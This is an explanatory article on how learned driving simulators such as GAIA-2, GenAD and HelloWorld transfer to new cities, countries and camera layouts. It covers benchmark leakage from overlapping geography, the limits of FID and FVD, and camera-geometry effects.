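# How driving world models transfer to new places, sensors and vehicles, and whether diverse data matters more than more data

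## Driving world models and what it means for them to transfer

A driving world model is a learned simulator of road scenes. From a short stretch of driving and the car's next actions, it predicts what happens next, often as camera video. Companies and university groups train these models on recorded drives, then use them to make artificial footage and to test driving software without putting a vehicle on the road. The recordings come from particular streets, cameras and vehicles. A model transfers if it still works on other streets, with other cameras or for other vehicles.

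The software under test is usually a driving policy, the learned system that decides how the car moves. Policies are easy to confuse with world models because developers often train both on the same logs. A policy chooses an action given a scene, while a world model predicts the next scene given a scene and an action. Much of the published work on transfer measures policies, so it provides only indirect evidence about how world models transfer.

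### What goes in and what comes out

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in general as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Given the current state s and an action a, the model assigns probabilities to the next state s′, the next observation o′ (for a car, the next camera images) and a reward r, a number that rates the outcome. The state is a summary that the model has to infer from past observations and actions, because no camera captures everything that matters. Driving video simulators often leave out the reward.

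*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model from the British self-driving company Wayve, illustrates the definition. The action consists of the car's speed and its curvature (how sharply the path bends, equal to one divided by the turning radius). The user can also supply earlier video, 3D boxes that set the positions of other road users, the geometry of each camera, and labels for country, weather, time of day, speed limit and lane layout. The model then generates up to five camera views that are consistent with one another.

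The model does most of its work on a compressed version of the video. An encoder turns every eight frames from a camera into one small grid of numbers, a 384-fold reduction. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then starts from random noise and refines it in 50 steps into grids for the coming moments. The action and the other inputs guide each step. A decoder turns the grids back into images. For longer videos, the model repeats the procedure with its own output as the new past, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

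Driving world models can generate training data. GAIA-2 can redraw a sunny drive as a snowy one while keeping the car's path the same. Russell and colleagues also propose replicating Wayve's footage for any vehicle platform by swapping in that platform's camera parameters, which is a claim about transfer.

The other use is testing. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) separates open-loop tests, in which the simulated car follows the recorded path whatever the policy proposes, from closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions take effect and change what it meets next. For a policy that drives from camera images, a closed-loop test needs images that nobody filmed. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) generates them, along with matching lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses), using a world model built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose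 Genie 3, so that its driving system can practise rare situations before it meets them on the road. The news site The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that the announcement included no benchmark results and that the lidar output fits Waymo's own hardware. It is therefore unclear how well the model would work for other companies' vehicles. Wayve claims broader transfer for GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, GAIA-3 can run the same evaluation across different vehicle rigs, and early studies found that its simulated tests closely matched real driving results.

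### Video, boxes on a map, or an encoding

GAIA-2 and Waymo's model are sensor generators: they produce what the vehicle's cameras or lidars would record.

Object-level models represent each road user as a box with a position, heading and speed, place the boxes on a map and predict how they move, without producing images. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of data such models learn from, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It stores every tracked box ten times a second, together with lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights, and the task is to forecast the next eight seconds. The simulator that comes with the nuPlan dataset also moves boxes, but it doesn't use a learned model. Its cars follow the lane and keep their distance by a hand-written rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, and its pedestrians and cyclists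 replay their recorded movements.

Latent predictors forecast an encoding of the next moment, a list of numbers that summarises it, without turning it into an image. In Think2Drive, an example from Zeng and Dong's (2026) survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a policy practises on many rollouts of predicted encodings in parallel, which avoids the computation needed to generate images. GAIA-2 also computes in a compressed space, but it decodes the result into video. Because a latent predictor produces no images to inspect, researchers have to judge it by the decisions it supports or by its surprise score, which is the error between its prediction and its own encoding of what comes next.

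These differences determine how a change of domain can affect a model. A sensor generator has to handle new streets, cameras and vehicles. An object-level model doesn't take camera images as input, so a new sensor layout affects it only through the quality of the tracked boxes, but a switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic affects it directly. A latent predictor inherits whatever its encoder learned about one camera position, and the resulting faults are harder to notice because there are no images to inspect.

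### A Boston car and a London van

Suppose a company trains a model on cars in Boston and then wants to use it on a van in London. Traffic in London keeps left, and the signs, markings, buildings and driving habits are different. The sensor rig, which is the set of cameras, lidars and radars on the vehicle with their positions and properties, also changes. Each camera's intrinsics (its internal geometry, such as focal length and image centre) and extrinsics (its position and orientation on the vehicle) will probably differ on the van. The vehicle platform changes too, because the van has a different size, wheelbase, weight, steering and brakes.

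The height of a camera changes the road distance that each image row corresponds to. For a level camera at height h with focal length f, a point on flat road at distance Z appears f·h/Z pixels below the horizon. The row that shows a point 15 metres ahead on a car with its camera at 1.5 metres therefore shows a point 22 metres ahead on a van with its camera at 2.2 metres. A model that had learned only the car's geometry would draw a vehicle whose wheels touch the road at that row almost 50% too large in the van's view.

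If the view in the generated London video drifts towards the middle of the road, the model may be carrying over right-hand traffic from Boston, the new camera may sit further to one side, or the longer van may really take a wider line through the bend. These look much alike on screen. The company could separate them by recording from a van in Boston and a car in London, but two places, two camera rigs and two vehicles make eight combinations, and it has recordings from one and wants to use the model in another. Rig and vehicle are especially hard to separate because the cameras are bolted to the body.

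Some datasets allow a cleaner comparison. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts in Boston and Singapore, so the place varies while the sensor layout and vehicle model stay the same. Wayve changed the camera positions on its vehicles over several years, so camera layout is less closely tied to vehicle in its data.

A domain is one combination of place, sensor rig and vehicle from which data comes. Zero-shot transfer means using a model in a domain it was not trained on. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of data from the new domain. Developers estimate zero-shot performance before deployment with a geographic hold-out, in which they keep whole areas out of the training data and test the model there, as Wayve did with GAIA-2.

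### Why a random split flatters a model

It is more common to shuffle the recorded clips and set some aside for testing. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), for instance, randomly split 1,000 annotated scenes into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Each clip is in only one set, but clips from the same street can easily end up in different sets.

Test fleets drive the same streets repeatedly. *Memorize What Matters* (2024) uses 267 videos from 20 locations in the Las Vegas part of nuPlan, about thirteen passes per location. If each pass independently has a 70 per cent chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test clip has no training clip from the same location is 0.3 to the twelfth power, or about one in two million.

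In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) found that 79 per cent of validation samples and 85 per cent of test samples in nuScenes lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures are 45 and 42 per cent. They retrained online mapping models, which draw the lanes and road edges around the car from its sensors, on splits that keep training and test areas apart. The best camera-based model on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP, a score out of 100 for how closely the drawn lines match the real map. On Argoverse 2 it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Both tests used new neighbourhoods in cities the model had trained on, which the researchers call near extrapolation. When they held out whole cities or districts (far extrapolation), the same model averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

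In another experiment, they used four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. The score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. Almost all of the apparent benefit came from better memorization of streets that were also in the test set.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same weakness in driving policies. They studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark made from nuPlan recordings, in which 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They compared two versions of each policy, one trained on the original split and one trained on data from other areas. Both were scored on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, so that differences in test difficulty would not affect the comparison. Policies that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when their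 training data came from other areas. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5. For DiffusionDrive, the policy with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where an earlier training drive had passed and 0.7 where none had. When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive also mapped road that no camera could see almost as accurately as road in plain view, which suggests that it had memorised places.

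In a contrary result, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of a policy called DrivoR and saw no drop on a benchmark that partly uses re-rendered scenes. They concluded that memorised locations probably do not explain driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on logged scenes and found losses of about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. However, they used DiffusionDrive and another policy instead of DrivoR, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other. Re-rendering may also disturb the cues that let a policy recognise a street, which Poh and colleagues did not test.

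None of this work measured a simulator, but the same mechanism should apply. A video model that continues a clip from a familiar street can reproduce the façades and road layout from its training data, so a score based on resemblance to the real footage will overstate its skill.

### What the scores measure

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two piles of images, one real and one generated. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numbers. For each pile one computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those lists, and the score is

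‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

which is zero when the two piles match in both respects. Lower is better. FID treats frames one at a time, so a video with its frames shuffled gets exactly the score of the video in order. The network also shrinks each image to 299 by 299 pixels, which costs distant pedestrians and traffic lights most of their detail. And because the score depends on the real pile, an FID from London and an FID from Boston do not share a scale.

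FVD (Fréchet video distance) applies the same formula to the output of a network that processes whole clips, so it can detect flicker and implausible motion. It doesn't measure whether the video follows the commands, so a model that ignored the steering input and always drove smoothly along a believable street could score well. It also matches human judgement imperfectly. Russell and colleagues found that a related score based on the movement of tracked points agreed better with people's sense of temporal consistency. GAIA-2's prediction loss on validation data agreed best with human preference overall.

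Camera-control error measures how closely a generated video follows the requested camera path. A separate program estimates the camera's path from the video, and the error is the difference between that path and the requested one, usually given as an angle for rotation and a distance for position. Small angles matter, because two degrees of unwanted rotation shift an object 30 metres ahead sideways by about a metre. The measure covers only the camera, so other cars could melt into each other without affecting it. The path estimate can also fail in blurred or featureless footage. With a single camera the absolute scale is uncertain, so a video that moves at the wrong speed throughout may still have a low error.

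A simulator that scores well on all of these may still be unfit for testing. Zeng and Dong stress that better visual quality does not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving.

### The public datasets and the cities they share

Most public results on transfer use a handful of datasets. Some dataset names refer to several collections with different contents, so the table lists each collection separately.

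| Dataset | Hours | Cities | Countries | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 | Boston, Singapore | 2 | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars |
| nuPlan | 1,282 (128 with sensor data) | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 2 | Cameras, top and side lidars |
| Argoverse 2, sensor set | about 4.2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | 1 | 9 cameras, 2 lidars |
| Argoverse 2, motion set | 763 | The same six | 1 | Object tracks and maps only |
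| Waymo Open, perception | 6.4 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1 | 5 cameras, 5 lidars |
| Waymo Open, motion | 574 | San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle, Phoenix | 1 | Object tracks and maps |
| Waymo Open, end-to-end | about 12 | Anonymised | Not stated | 8 cameras |
| OpenDV-2K | 2,059 | At least 244 | At least 40 | Mostly uncalibrated front cameras |

Some sources give 1,500 hours for nuPlan because *NuPlan* (2021) announced that amount before the release. The cities for the Waymo motion dataset come from *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), which takes them from Waymo's own page. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, give about 12 hours for the end-to-end set, but its 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would total about 22. For *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues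 (2024) assembled OpenDV-2K mainly from YouTube and used a language model to estimate its cities and countries from video titles.

The datasets also differ in how they hold data out. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, took the test scenes of Waymo's perception set from a separate geographic area. Some cities in the end-to-end set occur only in its test portion. Yang and colleagues reserved all the videos of three YouTubers for validation, so no one's footage appears in both training and validation, but the same city can.

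Testing on a different dataset does not guarantee a new place either. Boston and Singapore are in both nuScenes and nuPlan, and Pittsburgh is in both nuPlan and Argoverse 2. Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion set both include Detroit, and cover the neighbouring towns of Palo Alto and Mountain View respectively. OpenDV-2K contains nuScenes and nuPlan, so a model trained on all of it cannot be tested zero-shot on either. Training only on its 1,747 hours of YouTube video avoids this problem, as does testing on Waymo Open or Argoverse 2, neither of which is in OpenDV-2K.

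The nuPlan team drove Chrysler Pacifica minivans in Boston and the nuScenes team drove small Renaults there, so moving a model between their Boston data changes the sensor rig and the vehicle but not the city. The table is much less useful for the London van. Singapore is the only city listed where traffic drives on the left, and it supplies just 6.1 per cent of the training scenes in the original NAVSIMv1 split.

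## New countries and cities

Suppose the company ships its Boston car, with the same cameras, to London. Only the place changes, but London differs from Boston in several ways, and a model could learn some of these differences without footage from there.

Traffic keeps left in Britain, Japan and Singapore. This determines where oncoming vehicles appear, which turn crosses their path and which way a roundabout runs. Where local footage is missing, footage from another left-hand country would probably be a better substitute than mirrored footage from a right-hand country. Mirroring imitates left-hand traffic, but it also reverses the lettering on every sign, and mirrored footage of Boston still shows Boston's signals and road markings.

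Traffic signals and road markings differ by country too. A British traffic light shows red and amber together before it turns green, while an American one goes straight from red to green. The line between opposing lanes is yellow in the United States and white in Britain. A model can learn to draw these signals and markings from unlabeled dashcam video, as long as the video comes from a country with the same conventions.

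A simulator often receives the road layout as an input, which makes a new layout less of a problem, but the model still has to predict how traffic will behave at an unfamiliar junction.

The mix of road users varies even between datasets from the same country. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) sampled 5,000 scenes each from Waymo's motion dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. The Waymo scenes averaged 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians, and the Boston scenes averaged 52 vehicles and 22 pedestrians.

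Yielding customs are probably the hardest part of driving to learn from data collected elsewhere. A model has to learn them from how road users time their movements around each other over several seconds, because a single image doesn't show whether drivers normally stop for someone waiting at a crossing, or who goes first when two cars reach a narrow gap together. The data also has to come from places with similar habits.

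Perspective, shadows and the spray behind a lorry on a wet road are the same everywhere, so a model may produce convincing pictures of a new country well before it reproduces how people drive there. Neither FID nor FVD measures whether a driver gave way when local custom required it.

### From London to YouTube

Wayve trained its first driving world model, GAIA-1 (2023), on video from a single city, London. Yang and colleagues put the training set at 4,700 hours of the company's own video, all recorded with cameras in fixed or similar positions, and the model's size at about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They argued that such data would limit the model in unseen places, but they could not test this.

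Yang and colleagues trained their model, GenAD (2024), on OpenDV-2K, which covers 40 or more countries unevenly. They counted 36.4 million clips from the United States and 12.9 million from China, out of roughly 60 million in the YouTube part. These two countries, where traffic keeps right almost everywhere, supply about four-fifths of that part. Yang and colleagues also estimated 58 million frames of normal weather and half a million of snow.

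GenAD is built on SDXL, a general text-to-image model. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned SDXL on single driving images so that it could draw roads. They then froze those layers, added new ones that connect frames over time, and trained the new layers on four-second clips at two frames a second. GenAD takes two past frames and a short text, which combines a command such as "turn left" with a description of the scene, and generates the next six frames.

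The zero-shot test used three datasets that are not in OpenDV-2K: Waymo's perception data and two older European collections, KITTI and Cityscapes. GenAD and several competing models were given the same starting frames, and the paper compares their results side by side. Two general models that animate still images, I2VGen-XL and VideoCrafter1, drifted away from the starting frames. DMVFN, a video predictor trained on Cityscapes, distorted the shapes of objects, especially in footage from other datasets. GenAD's frames look better than those from all three models.

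The evidence on all three datasets is pictures without scores, so readers cannot tell how much quality GenAD loses away from its training data, or whether the printed examples are typical. The datasets may also be less new to the model than "zero-shot" suggests. Waymo recorded its perception data in California and Arizona, and GenAD's YouTube training videos cover 40 of the 50 American states, so the training set may well include the streets of San Francisco.

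Yang and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on nuScenes alone. On nuScenes, both versions had an FID of 15.4, but the full model had a better FVD (184 against 244). On Waymo, the nuScenes-only copy did poorly, and its video drifted towards the look of nuScenes. The same problem could occur with the London van, with the model generating streets that look like those in its training data.

That comparison supports broad training data, but the Waymo finding is again based on pictures. The full model also trained on 374 times as much video as the copy, from far more places, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and amount.

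Yang and colleagues say they didn't publish scores partly because the competing image-animation models do not reproduce the input image as a frame of their video, which makes a fair FVD comparison difficult. They add that FVD can overlook unrealistic repetition and favour small movements. The first reason doesn't apply to the nuScenes-only copy, which has the same design and takes the same inputs as the full model. They could have scored both models on Waymo as they did on nuScenes, and even an imperfect score would have been more informative than a few frames.

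The videos from the three YouTubers reserved for validation include drives in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Denmark, Hungary and the American state of Maine, none of which appears in the training videos. There are no separate scores for these places, so there is no direct measure of transfer to them. The only scores on the validation videos come from a comparison of design choices, which used variants trained on part of the data. The variant with the full design reached an FID of 17.7 and an FVD of 190 over the whole validation set.

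GenAD's zero-shot results are also weak evidence of how well it can be controlled in new places. The version tested on Waymo, KITTI and Cityscapes follows text commands. Yang and colleagues trained the model further on nuScenes to make a simulator that follows an exact path, then tested it on the same dataset. The error between the requested path and their estimate of the path in the video was 2.02, compared with 2.54 for the text-only model and 0.90 for real video. Nobody measured whether the model follows a path equally well in a country it hasn't seen, which matters more for testing a driving policy than whether the buildings look right. Yang and colleagues published some failure cases, including one from Waymo.

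### GAIA-2 and its country label

Wayve collected far more video for GAIA-2 than GenAD had, but from far fewer countries. Russell and colleagues used about 25 million two-second clips, recorded between 2019 and 2024 in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. If none of the clips overlap, that is about 13,900 hours, three times what GAIA-1 had and nearly seven times the size of OpenDV-2K. Traffic drives on the left in the United Kingdom and on the right in the other two countries. Russell and colleagues do not give the number of clips from each country, so the British share is unclear.

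GAIA-2 takes the country as one of several input labels. For each possible value of a label, the model stores a learned list of numbers. When a user chooses Germany, every layer of the transformer can use the list for Germany. During training, the researchers removed each label 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and sometimes removed all of them at once. GAIA-2 therefore also learned to generate video without a country label, by inferring the place from whatever other information it has.

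The published examples suggest that GAIA-2 learned some national conventions from the countries in its training data. Given only the speed profile of a car pulling away from a stop, it generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. For a car slowing to a halt, it put a London taxi in front. For a sharp left curve at low speed, it generated a U-turn at an American intersection. The examples don't show how often GAIA-2 gets such details right.

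The country label has only three values. To generate French streets, someone would have to leave the label out and either start from French footage or describe France in words. GAIA-2 accepts text through CLIP, a network that places images and sentences in one shared numerical space. Russell and colleagues used text to request urban, mountainous and coastal settings, but they didn't try a fourth country.

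A country label also covers many features at once. In GAIA-2's data, left-hand traffic occurs only in Britain, so it always appears with British signs, British lights and mostly British buildings. The model has no examples showing that these features can occur separately. A simulator for Tokyo needs left-hand traffic with Japanese signs, and one for Paris needs right-hand traffic with French signs rather than German or American ones. GAIA-2 might be able to recombine what it has learned, particularly if it starts from real footage of the new city, but no published test has checked this. Adding data from a fourth country, one that drives on the left, would help the model separate the side of the road from other British features, even if it added only a modest number of hours.

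Russell and colleagues also balanced the data over combinations of conditions, instead of balancing each condition by itself. In an invented example, 1,000 clips could be half British and half German, and half wet and half dry, yet all 500 wet clips could be British and all 500 dry ones German. The model then couldn't separate the effect of being in Germany from the effect of dry weather, and it would have to guess what Munich looks like in the rain. Counting clips for each of the four combinations would show that two have none. The researchers say they aimed to capture realistic combinations, such as the weather and light typical of a region, so they presumably didn't try to give every combination the same number of clips. They publish neither the target shares nor the result.

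Two-second clips may be too short for GAIA-2 to learn a country's customs of yielding. They can show what a zebra crossing looks like and how fast a car brakes, but a driver and a pedestrian often take longer to settle who goes first, as do two drivers at a four-way stop. In a longer video, GAIA-2 has to assemble the whole exchange from short pieces. It would probably learn a country's appearance more easily than its yielding customs, and the published metrics would not detect the difference.

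GAIA-2 was tested on areas held out of its training data, which guards against memorised streets inflating the results. Few published driving simulators use such a careful hold-out. However, the held-out areas are in the same three countries as the training data. Russell and colleagues do not say how far these areas are from the nearest training street, so the test could be either near or far extrapolation, in the terms Lilja and colleagues used for mapping models.

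The GAIA-2 paper plots scores for areas outside the training set over the course of training, using 1,024 samples that the model generated without past video. The scores improve, with some noise from the small sample. The paper has no matching curve for areas inside the training set, so how much worse the model does in a new neighbourhood remains unknown. It also reports no scores by country and no test in an unseen country. Wayve's published results on entering new countries concern its driving policy, not GAIA-2.

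GAIA-2 gives good reason to think that one simulator can cover three countries and that its images stay good in parts of those countries it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show that the simulator would work in a fourth country. GAIA-2's training data also vary in camera positions and vehicles, which may help for other reasons.

### Starting from general video

Developers of newer driving world models start from a large video model that someone else trained on footage of all kinds, then fine-tune it on driving data. The original footage already includes snow, crowds, palm trees and night-time streets, so the driving data need not include examples of all of them.

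*HelloWorld* (2026) describes this approach in detail. The model has two billion parameters and starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model from Nvidia. The developers first train it on driving logs and other video. The only control signal they need at this stage is the camera's path, which software can recover from almost any video shot with a moving camera, though often without its true scale. Later stages use only fleet data, first to make the views from seven cameras consistent with one another and then to add control through maps and 3D boxes.

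By the developers' count, fleet video makes up 35.1 per cent of the first-stage training windows, each 29 frames long. Most of the rest comes from two collections of general-purpose video, SpatialVID (27.1 per cent) and the walking footage in Sekai (20.4 per cent). There are also indoor scans and a few per cent of video game footage. These percentages are for the mixture before the developers split each fleet window into seven single-camera samples. If they then drew samples evenly, fleet video would make up about 79 per cent of what the model saw. The developers state that the percentages are not the model's actual exposure, which they don't report.

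The HelloWorld team cut its fleet data from about 1.86 million clips to 497,773. They kept every clip with a rare label, such as a tunnel, a roundabout or roadworks, and trimmed the common ones, starting with redundant clips from the same city, vehicle and day. The share of clips with rain rose from 3.7 to 13.9 per cent. The procedure uses the city mainly to spot duplicates and doesn't aim to balance places. The team doesn't name the cities or countries in its fleet data.

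On nuScenes, the model reached an FID of 7.75 and an FVD of 41.08 for short videos, compared with 15.4 and 184 for GenAD. The team lists nuScenes separately from its training sources, as a benchmark for comparison with other models, so the model may never have trained on it. If so, these scores would be among the better numerical evidence for zero-shot transfer of a driving simulator. But the team doesn't present the result as a zero-shot test, and it reports Boston and Singapore together. A separate score for Singapore would show whether the model can handle left-hand traffic.

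*4D-WAM* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from another general video model, Wan2.2. Its world-action model predicts the coming video and the car's own path together, so it is partly a simulator and partly a driving policy. The model is trained on the nuPlan-based NAVSIM benchmark. During training, a frozen network estimates depth and scene geometry from both the predicted and the real frames, and the model is penalised where the two estimates differ. This is meant to stop objects such as a passing truck from changing shape.

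On the first version of NAVSIM, the model scored 90.9 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Most of that version's test scenes are on streets that also appear in the training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model drives in new places. As a test on unfamiliar footage, Fu and colleagues ran the model on Waymo data without further training and showed its planned paths drawn over several scenes, including turns and night driving. The planned paths closely follow the recorded ones.

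Fu and colleagues describe this test as qualitative. It has no score and plots only the planned path, which comes from the policy half of the model, so it doesn't show whether the predicted video of a Waymo street is any good. It also doesn't test transfer to a new country, since nuPlan and Waymo both recorded mainly in the United States. They suggest that their geometric training promotes transfer, but they don't run the version without it on Waymo, so the transfer might come from the general video model instead, or the task may be easy.

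Starting from a general pretrained model is unlikely to be enough. GenAD's full model began from SDXL, and the copy trained on nuScenes probably did too, yet that copy's output still reverted to the look of nuScenes when it was given Waymo footage. Training on a narrow dataset can apparently suppress much of the variety learned earlier. HelloWorld avoids this in its first training stage by mixing general video into the driving data, but later stages drop the general video. Even a general model that keeps its variety contributes mostly knowledge of appearance and motion. Videos of walking tours and house interiors show almost nothing about who gives way at an unmarked junction.

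### Models that move road users as objects

Object-level models do not have to draw unfamiliar buildings, so testing them in a new city shows more directly how well they model the movement of road users. The best-documented transfer test of this kind, by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, measures driving policies rather than simulators, but it is still relevant to simulators because the policies learn from the same boxes and maps.

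The researchers trained policies by trial and error inside MetaDrive, a simulator that replays recorded scenes with other vehicles that can react. Each policy received distances to obstacles and road edges, the car's own state and ten points along its route. It was rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions and leaving the road. The researchers used five training algorithms, each with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure. This gave ten policies per dataset, each trained on 5,000 scenes. They tested every policy, without further training, on 1,000 validation scenes from its own dataset and 1,000 from the other.

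Averaged over the ten policies, their results are as follows. Success means that the car reached its destination.

| Tested on | Trained on | Success (%) | Left the road (%) | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 84.7 | 18.3 | 1.69 |
| Waymo | nuPlan (Boston) | 72.1 | 30.0 | 3.44 |
| nuPlan (Boston) | nuPlan (Boston) | 74.7 | 18.5 | 2.60 |
| nuPlan (Boston) | Waymo | 68.0 | 11.8 | 3.25 |

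Policies transferred better from Waymo to Boston than from Boston to Waymo. On Waymo scenes, policies trained on Boston data left the road far more often than local policies and had twice the safety cost, and their success rate was 12.6 points lower. On Boston scenes, policies trained on Waymo data had a success rate 6.7 points lower than that of local policies and a safety cost a quarter higher, but they stayed on the road more reliably.

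The conclusion depends on comparing policies with local ones on the same test scenes. This is fairer than comparing each policy with its own score at home, because it keeps the difficulty fixed. The home comparison reverses the order. The Boston policies fell only from 74.7 to 72.1 per cent when they moved, while the Waymo policies fell from 84.7 to 68.0. However, the Boston scenes seem to be harder, since even local policies succeed less often there, and this lowers the score of any policy moved to Boston.

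Transfer also varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. A Boston policy trained with an algorithm called OnCRPO reached its destination in 90 per cent of Waymo scenes, compared with 82 per cent for the Waymo-trained version, but its safety cost was almost three times as high. In the other direction, a Waymo policy that combined the CPO algorithm with the extra network had a higher success rate than its Boston-trained counterpart (83 against 78 per cent) and a lower safety cost. The extra network didn't reliably improve transfer, as it lowered the safety cost in six of the ten transfer cases and raised success in five. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's significance tests compare policies with and without the network, so they don't rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the two directions.

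Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to the greater diversity of the Waymo scenes, citing more vehicles, longer recorded paths (130 metres against 90) and more intersections. This is plausible, and the equal number of training scenes rules out the simplest alternative, a difference in the amount of data. Their evidence for diversity is weak, though. A higher average number of vehicles means busier scenes, which may be no more varied, and the Boston scenes have nearly twice as many pedestrians. Geography is a better argument, since the full Waymo motion dataset covers six cities and the nuPlan sample covers one. Even so, training on busier roads might prepare a policy for quieter ones even if the busier roads are no more varied. Both datasets in this test come from American roads, so the experiment tests transfer to new cities but not to new countries.

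A simulator that moves road users raises a further question, because it has to supply everyone else's behaviour. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, built one that learns from nuScenes and turns safe scenes into dangerous ones, so that developers can test policies against them. Starting from a recorded scene, it finds the road user whose caution keeps the scene safe. For two vehicles whose paths cross, it scores the danger as

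s = v / (Δt + 0.5),

where v is their relative speed in metres per second and Δt is the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point, in seconds. At 10 metres per second, vehicles that arrive three seconds apart score 2.9, and vehicles half a second apart score 10. The program picks the road user with the highest risk, giving priority to crossing paths over cars that follow one another. It then steers that road user towards the crossing point and shrinks the gap in arrival times while the model generates the new movements. Everyone else responds as the model learned to expect from its training data.

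Some of this should transfer well. Relative speed and arrival time mean the same thing in Boston and in Las Vegas, and the map supplies the local road layout. The responses of other road users are less certain to transfer, because the model learned them from drivers in two cities. Where local drivers brake earlier or yield less readily, a generated near miss could look realistic but not match how people drive there.

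On nuScenes, the method raised the collision rate over long simulations to 22.7 per cent, from 12.3 per cent for the strongest competing method. Its movements also stayed closer to the recorded ones, with an average displacement error of 1.88 against 2.09. Jing and colleagues report that the model also worked zero-shot on nuPlan, with the most realistic movements of the methods they compared. This result is more relevant than the policy results because it concerns an actual simulator, but a ranking against other methods doesn't show how much realism was lost in the move to nuPlan. The natural comparison would be with a model trained on nuPlan itself. Two of nuPlan's four cities are also in nuScenes, so the change of location is smaller than it sounds.

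## New camera and lidar layouts

Suppose the company now keeps its car in Boston and only moves the cameras. The streets, signs and driving habits stay the same, but the images change differently during the same drive. A world model trained on the old layout can mistake this for a change in the car's motion.

### Why a higher camera looks like a slower car

In the London van example, a point on the road at distance Z appeared y = f·h/Z pixels below the horizon, with f the focal length and h the camera's height. As the car drives towards the point at speed v, the point slides down the image. Its speed in pixels per second is

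f·h·v / Z² = v·y² / (f·h).

If a car drives at 10 metres per second and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the road 100 pixels below the horizon moves at 67 pixels per second in the image when the camera is 1.5 metres up, and at 45 when it is 2.2 metres up. A model trained only on footage from the lower camera has learned that 45 pixels per second at that point means 6.8 metres per second. When it continues a clip from the higher camera, it will probably treat the car as about a third slower than it is. If a user asks it to simulate 10 metres per second for the higher camera, it will make the road move almost 50 per cent too fast.

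Turning the camera causes a similar confusion. When a car drives straight ahead, the scene in a forward-facing camera spreads out from the centre of the image. If the camera is turned five degrees to one side, that point shifts by 87 pixels, which the original camera would record only if the car were sliding diagonally. The camera's position along the car also matters, because the front of the car swings sideways in a bend. At 5 metres per second around a bend with a 20-metre radius, a camera 1.5 metres ahead of the rear axle moves sideways at 0.38 metres per second, and one 3.5 metres ahead moves sideways at 0.88 metres per second.

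*OmniNWM* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem a geometric covariate shift, meaning that the camera geometry in use lies outside the range the model trained on. Many earlier driving simulators take the car's motion as speed and steering angle, or as waypoints (future positions on the road). These inputs leave out the camera, so the model's weights encode a conversion from the car's motion to image motion that is fixed for one rig. Adding the camera's mounting position as an input doesn't solve this by itself. If every training car has its cameras in the same places, as the two nuScenes cars did, that input never changes and nothing in training teaches the model to use it.

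### GAIA-2's learned camera code

GAIA-2 takes each camera's geometry as an input and learns how to use it from many rigs. One encoder rescales the focal lengths and image centre from the intrinsics and passes them through a learned layer to produce a vector. Two more encoders do the same for the extrinsics and for the distortion coefficients, which describe how the lens bends straight lines. GAIA-2 adds the three vectors to form one code for the camera.

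The compressed video has 420 tokens per camera at each time step, one for every patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The model adds the camera's code to each token, along with encodings of the patch's position in the image and the frame's time. It repeats this at the start of each of its 22 transformer blocks. The time encoding lets one model handle cameras that record 20, 25 or 30 frames a second.

Every token from a camera receives the same code, so the network has to learn from examples how that code and a patch's position in the image together determine the patch's viewing direction. The design doesn't guarantee correct geometry for a camera unlike those in training. The examples came from Wayve's fleet, which had three car models, two van types and varied camera positions. The researchers also removed each camera view 10 per cent of the time during training, which should help the model work on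 a rig that lacks one of the cameras.

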